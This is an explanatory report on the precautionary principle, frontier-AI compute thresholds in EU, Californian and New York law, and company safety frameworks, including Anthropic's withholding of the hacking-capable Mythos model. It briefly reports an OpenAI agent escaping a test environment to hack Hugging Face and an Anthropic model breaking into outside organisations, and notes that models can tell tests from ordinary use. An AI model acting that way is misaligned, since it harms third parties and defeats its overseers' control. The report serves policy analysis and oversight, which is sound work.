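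The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a precaution must pass the same test that justified it. If a regulator bans a crop because of a plausible serious harm, the ban must not create an equally plausible harm of the same severity. This avoids the contradiction because a remote danger no longer cancels out a well-supported one. The Commission had moved in this direction in 2000, when it said that precautions should be proportionate, open to revision, and based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting.

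Steel's answer defends a moderate principle, but not the promise the seven governments made. For GM crops, that principle would probably have supported field trials, monitoring and a pause with an end date. It would also have required governments to count what they lost by waiting.

### What refusal cost

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies from around the world. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and cut chemical pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in developing countries and for insect-resistant crops. Most European farmers have good alternatives and fewer of the relevant pests, so they probably lost less by going without GM crops than these averages suggest.

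A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no sign that American yields of maize, soya and cotton had risen faster after farmers adopted GM varieties. It also found that heavy use of one weedkiller on GM crops had produced resistant weeds, a serious problem in some regions. The review compared disease patterns in North Americans, who had eaten GM food for two decades, with those in western Europeans, who had eaten little, and found no differences that it could attribute to the food.

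Europe's refusal therefore seems to have prevented little or no harm to health. It spared some farmland from heavier weed control and gave shoppers a choice many wanted. The cost to European consumers was modest, partly because the refusal was incomplete. GM maize covered about 1% of the EU's maize area, but European livestock depended on imported GM feed, according to *USDA* (2021), the pro-GM Genetic Literacy Project's extract from an American government report.

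The harm may have been much greater in poorer countries. Golden Rice contains added genes that make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of this vitamin blinds and kills many young children. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a decade of delay.

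That estimate assumes that the rice was ready from about 2000, which is doubtful. The first version contained very little beta-carotene, and developers announced a much better one only in 2005. *Disembedding grain* (Stone and Glover, 2016) found that the rice had done poorly in Philippine test plots, and that breeding problems explained the delay better than protests did. Ingo Potrykus, one of the rice's inventors, blamed excessive regulation. Both probably contributed, since strict rules also slow breeding. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024, citing the precautionary principle. The case for blaming opponents is much stronger after 2021, when a finished product existed, than before.

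### The 2026 law on gene editing

Newer techniques such as CRISPR let breeders change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place without leaving a foreign gene behind. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the old GM rules covered such plants. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a regulation that loosens those rules, after three years of negotiation.

*Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes two categories in the EU's new rules for gene-edited plants. Plants in the first have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once regulators have checked this, they will treat the plants much like ordinary ones. Plants in the second have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment and approval. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports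 that Parliament insisted on keeping weedkiller-resistant and insecticide-producing plants out of the first category. Food from first-category plants will carry no label, but their seeds will. The rules apply from mid-2028.

This brings the EU closer to regulating the product rather than the process used to make it, which it chose to regulate 36 years ago. Campaigners call the change deregulation by the back door, according to AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026). The change does not help older GM crops. *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025) reports that MON810 is still the only one European farmers may grow, and that Spain has about 95% of the area. It was easier to write a rule for a new technique than to win acceptance for one the public had already rejected.

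### Safety findings and consent

European scientists had largely agreed that the approved crops were safe to eat, which is far more agreement than AI experts have reached about frontier models. Shoppers still refused the crops because they saw little benefit in maize designed for farmers, they had been unable to avoid GM soya when it first appeared, and many distrusted the people who told them it was safe. An AI company that publishes excellent test results could face the same refusal if people feel it has imposed the technology on them. It may have an advantage, though, because many users benefit directly from its products.

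Governments would find AI much harder to keep out than GM crops. A GM crop arrives as seed or cargo and grows in fields where inspectors can test it, but people can use a foreign AI model over the internet, or download it if the developer has published the weights. A ban on AI would also protect a country less. American GM maize does not affect a Danish farm that doesn't plant it, but a criminal abroad can use an AI model to attack Danish software even if Denmark bans the model.

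## Computing thresholds in European and American AI law

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI models, and all three decide which models to cover mainly by training compute. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and ten times that, 10^26 FLOP, in the two states. A company may train and sell a model above these thresholds if it meets extra duties such as testing and reporting. Some draft treaties would instead forbid training above caps that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts at 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

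### Why lawmakers count operations

A law about dangerous abilities would ideally name them, but the European Commission says in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) that these models do too many different things for a precise list to be feasible. It calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but one that companies can estimate fairly easily.

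Companies can also estimate training compute early, because they choose a model's size and the amount of text before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that a regulator can therefore ask for a risk assessment before the model exists. The paper also argues that the burden on industry is light, since only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

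The usual rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or word-pieces in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, roughly the size of the largest Llama model that Meta released in 2024, needs:

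6 × 400,000,000,000 × 15,000,000,000,000 = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is 3.6 times the European threshold and about a third of the American one.

Engineers can check the figure from the number of chips used and how long they ran. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the Commission's example of a model that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 490 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly half the advertised maximum. At the same rate, training the 400-billion-parameter model would take 16,000 chips 53 days. Few companies make such chips, and a building full of them uses a lot of electricity, so a large training run is much harder to hide than a new algorithm.

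Regulators mostly rely on what companies report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent way to check whether a company had reported its compute accurately or disclosed all its training runs.

### The European presumption of systemic risk

The Commission uses two thresholds. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model also poses a systemic risk, meaning one that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market.

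The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It can then try to rebut the presumption, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that its argument must rest on what the model can do. A company could argue, for instance, that inefficient training produced a mediocre model, but it could not get an exemption by showing that its customers pose no danger.

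The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It may do this on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientists. The criteria include the model's size and how many businesses use it. After six months, the developer may ask the Commission to reconsider if it has new reasons.

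*Article 51* also requires the European Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. The Commission can do so by a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. Correcting the threshold should therefore be much easier than correcting Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research, which needs an Act of Parliament. In the version of the law dated 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25.

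A developer whose model poses a systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. Developers of open-source models are normally exempt from some paperwork, but not if their model poses a systemic risk. None of these duties limits how much larger a company's next model can be.

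### The first European investigations

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

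Beyond imposing duties on providers, the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It would need evidence about the particular model; a high FLOP count alone would not be enough.

Regnier was answering a question about OpenAI's agents. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission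 was preparing formal investigations that could open within weeks. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

Nobody disputes that these companies train models above 10^25 FLOP, but people disagree about whether the Act applies to the two incidents, because it exempts research and both occurred during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers this. If they are right, the law leaves a gap during internal testing, when a new model is least well understood.

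The AI Office is also small. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 employees work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### California's first attempt and the veto

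The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required companies to report larger training runs to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators had already used the same number.

State senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would also have required a yearly outside audit from 2026 and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours.

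SB 1047 also came closer to setting a limit than the other laws. It would have forbidden a company to release a model, or to use it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill. After winning some amendments, Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

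Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model. A large model answering routine customer questions would face the same strict rules as one helping to run a power grid.

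Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. They concluded in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that thresholds are imperfect because most risks rise gradually while a threshold divides models into two groups. Lawmakers therefore have to compromise between what they care about and what can be measured.

### The laws that passed

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. His objection to counting compute had evidently not been decisive. The duties had changed, however, and SB 53 omits the vetoed bill's ban on releasing a dangerous model and its compulsory audit.

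Instead, a large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it. Catastrophic risks are those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer must publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

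A company that adopted a weak framework and followed it would probably comply with the law, because it sets no minimum level of safety. Outsiders can at least read the framework and compare it with what the company does.

New York followed a similar course. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The agreed changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's, and created an office in its financial regulator to supervise developers.

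| Law | Models and companies covered | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission | €15 million or 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for repeat violations | Vetoed in September 2024 |
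| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for companies with yearly revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP and yearly revenue above $500 million | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |

For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million under European law and $1 million per violation under Californian law. A single Californian fine would have little financial effect on a company of that size, though the publicity might concern it.

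The revenue test spares universities and small firms, but a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could also train a frontier model and escape most of the duties.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Under the US constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the yearly defence bill that autumn.

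In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal money for broadband. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after the order.

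Those who want to override the states argue that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. This worry is reasonable for AI law in general, since states have passed rules on subjects as varied as hiring software and chatbots for children, but it is weaker for the frontier laws because New York deliberately copied most of California's. Opponents of an override, including many Republican governors and legislators, replied that Congress was proposing to remove the states' rules without replacing them.

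### How well compute tracks capability

Newsom's warning about smaller models soon looked better founded than it had at the time of the veto. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives:

6 × 37,000,000,000 × 14,800,000,000,000 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model with a third of the computation set as the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. A month after releasing V3, it released R1, which it had built from V3 with comparatively little extra training. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's best public model on several tests of mathematics and programming. The European Commission could have designated such a model under its other criteria, but California and New York have no equivalent power.

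Better algorithms are one reason for the gap. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a model that needs 4 × 10^25 FLOP today could be matched in two years with an eighth as much, or 5 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds.

Developers can also shift computation from training to use, for instance by having a model try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that computes for longer before answering. The European threshold, the revoked federal order and Britain's voluntary code all leave out the compute a model uses to answer.

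*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a rough correction, which is to add the two kinds together on a logarithmic scale:

capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(compute per answer)

The weights a and b set how much each kind of compute contributes. If they were equal, a company could train with a hundredth of the compute and compensate by using a hundred times as much for each answer. This measure is probably more accurate than a count of training operations alone, but it would be awkward to put into law. The company knows its training compute when it releases the model, but customers decide later how long to let it run. Checking that would require monitoring individual requests, which Ansari notes raises much more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs.

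Another weakness is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens written by a larger model takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/200 of the European threshold, although the small model may pick up much of the larger one's skill. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by treating a smaller variant of a model as general-purpose if the original was, as Technology's Legal Edge explains. But a rival that collects a model's answers through a paid account may not know how much compute went into the original.

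A model can also use a lot of compute and still have narrow abilities. The European Commission gives examples of models that used 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech, sharpen images or play chess, and it excludes them from the general-purpose rules.

### How many models the thresholds catch

When the EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, only a few companies made models above it, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models. Far fewer had passed 10^26 FLOP, and xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, was probably one of the first.

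Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. In their forecast, the number of new models above each threshold grows every year because training runs have grown so fast. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold that matches the frontier when a legislature adopts it will be a tenth of the compute used for frontier models 20 months later.

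Whether lawmakers should raise or lower the threshold depends on which models they want to cover. They have to keep raising it to cover only the few most advanced models, but keep lowering it to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, because better algorithms let companies reach the same ability with less compute. The right direction also depends on how quickly defenders adapt. An ability to find software flaws might warrant strict rules until maintainers have repaired most of the flaws, and looser ones afterwards.

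Kumar and Manning also looked at a moving threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year, which a small regulator could handle. But a model would no longer be covered once another used more than ten times its compute, even if it was still just as dangerous. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

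### Defining the frontier by ability

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference in China, defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no threshold for compute or parameters. The boundary also depends on the tools and permissions a model has. This makes sense, since a model that can send money and run programs is more dangerous than the same model in a chat window. But a company's lawyers could not use this definition to work out whether next month's model will need a safety report.

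Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose combining three measures, each more accurate and more expensive than the last. Training compute sets a minimum level of scrutiny. General tests of ability refine that assessment, although developers may have trained on the questions, and the best models soon answer nearly all of them correctly. Tests for specific dangers, such as whether a model can help with biological weapons or copy itself to other computers, count most in deciding whether it belongs in the most restricted group. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, not developers, to make that decision.

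Relying on danger tests alone is a problem because a company can run them only once it has a model to test. By then it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars and started using the model internally. A low score can also mislead, because models can sometimes distinguish tests from ordinary use. Compute gives a regulator an early and fairly objective reason to examine a model, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is.

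A legislator could therefore use compute to decide which companies must test their models, and the test results to decide which safeguards those models need. European law already allows most of this, because Article 51 defines systemic risk by "high impact capabilities" and uses compute only as a basis for presuming that a model has them. To go further, the Commission would have to choose tests that developers can't easily train their models to pass, and decide what level of danger is unacceptable.

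## How AI companies set their own limits, and why Anthropic held back Mythos

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company writes its own. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, before the law passed. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, other companies promised to publish theirs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had kept the promise and six that had not.

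### From a danger to a safeguard

A company names a danger, such as a model that helps criminals break into computers, then sets a capability threshold for it and tests new models against that threshold. A model that reaches the threshold needs certain safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better protection against theft of the weights. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea with METR in 2023, explains that one aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A company that has promised not to train a model without them has a strong reason to get them ready.

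The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in effect since July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage the organisation that uses them. A model reaches the fourth, for automated research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at up to five times their cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

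OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It has two main capability levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

Google DeepMind's framework, in the 2025 version that Stelling and colleagues read, covers weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It is clearer than most frameworks about how well the company should protect a model's weights at each level of ability. It is vaguer about misuse, and lists safeguards the company "may include". It also has trial thresholds for models that might work against their users, but does not specify how much of that risk is acceptable.

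OpenAI had to apply its framework in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, and began rewriting the framework because it was out of date. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

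A threshold OpenAI had written in advance therefore led it to stop some profitable work. But OpenAI itself ran the tests, interpreted them and decided what to pause. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team responsible for this work in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### How the frameworks scored

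Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI published their scores in December 2025. They scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from established practice in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others checked it for consistency.

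| Framework | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best mark on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a lot without inventing new practices.

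The marks for risk tolerance were among the worst. No company said how likely a severe harm would have to be before it was unacceptable. OpenAI defined a harm as severe if it killed or badly injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but didn't say whether it would accept a 1% chance of such a harm or only one in a million.

AI companies are choosing how much danger other people should bear, largely without asking them. Almost every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning research and information from industry forums. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission held two public workshops and published a draft before it settled on 0.1%.

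The totals are low partly because the standard is demanding, since nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their methods. The scores also measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without the usual safety document. A careful company with a short framework, on the other hand, would score badly. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The version of Anthropic's framework that ranked first stayed in force for only two more months.

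### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026, when it announced a complete rewrite of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone.

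Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. The scientists who paused gene splicing in 1974 avoided this problem by asking every laboratory to stop at once.

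Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models past its threshold for automated research. If it is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its close competitors have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards, which is probably the case that worries people most. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is.

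The old promise was weaker than it sounded because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. OpenAI has a similar clause, but The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI may use it only if overall risk does not rise.

The research institute GovAI thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. But GovAI also warns in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. A safety promise matters most when competition makes it hard to keep, and Anthropic has now said publicly that it may not be able to keep one then.

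### Who checks Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report must explain why the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. The chief executive and a senior safety officer approve it. If the argument depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, must approve it too. An outside review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if a model has passed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

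It is hard to tell whether a model has passed that threshold, and Anthropic has reworded the definition twice since February. Under the July wording, steady progress does not meet the threshold, even if it would have been far slower without AI. METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help therefore does not settle whether they have passed it.

Anthropic claimed in its risk report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against human intentions was low. METR assessed this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. METR put less weight on the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling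 out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and those examples made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public report would probably have been too reassured. A favourable conclusion that depends on the models' limited ability also stops being valid as the models improve.

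### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day the company published its rewritten policy. For the first time, Anthropic had held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely, in case the model damaged the company's systems. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) announced that the company would not release the model to the public.

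Anthropic held back Mythos Preview mainly because of its skill at hacking. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks without human help. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, quotes Anthropic's results from a test on flaws in the Firefox browser. The previous model, Opus 4.6, produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Willison found the fix in OpenBSD's public records and confirmed the age of the code.

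According to the system card, Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for hacking. The company's best-known act of restraint was a judgement it made outside its own rules, and those rules would not require it to do the same again.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the first partners. Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

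In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners. When a user asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic accepted that this would also redirect some legitimate requests.

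One week is a short time to solve what Anthropic had just called a major challenge. The safeguards may have been almost ready on 2 June, or the company may have settled for a lower standard than it had described. The US government suspended access to both models later that month. Anthropic has since continued to divide access, offering *Claude Mythos 5.2* to vetted organisations and Fable 5.2, the same model with more safeguards, to everyone.

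### How many flaws people repaired

The nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 gave defenders a head start, and the repair figures show how much they could accomplish with it. Anthropic (2026) tracks open-source flaws found by all its Claude models on a public dashboard.

| What had happened by 2 November 2026 | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| A model identified a possible flaw | 37,966 |
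| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it was real | 6,009 |
| Someone reported it to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review, so some may be false alarms. About 12% of the reported flaws had a fix, and fewer than 2% of all possible flaws did.

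The dashboard shows more progress than Anthropic's separate ledger, in which VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported the same mismatch in September, when the ledger had 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. Over roughly the next two months, the dashboard added 208 fixes and the ledger only 15. Anthropic may also miss fixes that maintainers don't announce.

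Even on the higher count, repairs are slow. In November, 4,458 reported flaws had no recorded fix. At about 100 fixes a month, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to clear them, even if Anthropic sent no new reports. Some of those findings will turn out not to need a fix, which would shorten the list.

Many of the flaws are also less serious than Claude rated them. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that serious.

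Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws that had already been patched. At the time, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 it had confirmed. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic had made the release of Fable 5 depend on safeguards, never on a repair rate, and it released the model only 18 days after the update, clearly without waiting for open-source projects to catch up.

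Companies patch their own software much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, those customers used an ordinary public model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times the number of patches the dashboard shows for open-source projects from a year of findings. Businesses can change their own code, whereas open-source reports usually go to volunteers.

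A patch also protects only the people who install it. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. Publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is, so anyone who takes a month to update is exposed for most of that month.

### The charge that it was marketing

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on the blog Schneier on Security. He wrote that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically, that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws, and that almost nobody had patched the flaws it found. He also objected that Anthropic would not release details and simply asked for trust.

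There is good evidence that other models could find software flaws too. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Willison quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, who said AI-written reports had changed from obvious rubbish to real findings about a month before he spoke. Anthropic itself says many public models can find large numbers of flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received five findings from Mythos in an early test, and only one was a real vulnerability.

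Mythos Preview's advantage was larger in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Opus 4.6 had found the Firefox flaws in Anthropic's test but could rarely exploit them. The British government's AI Security Institute, which does not sell AI models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. Mozilla also found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6, although in a different version of Firefox.

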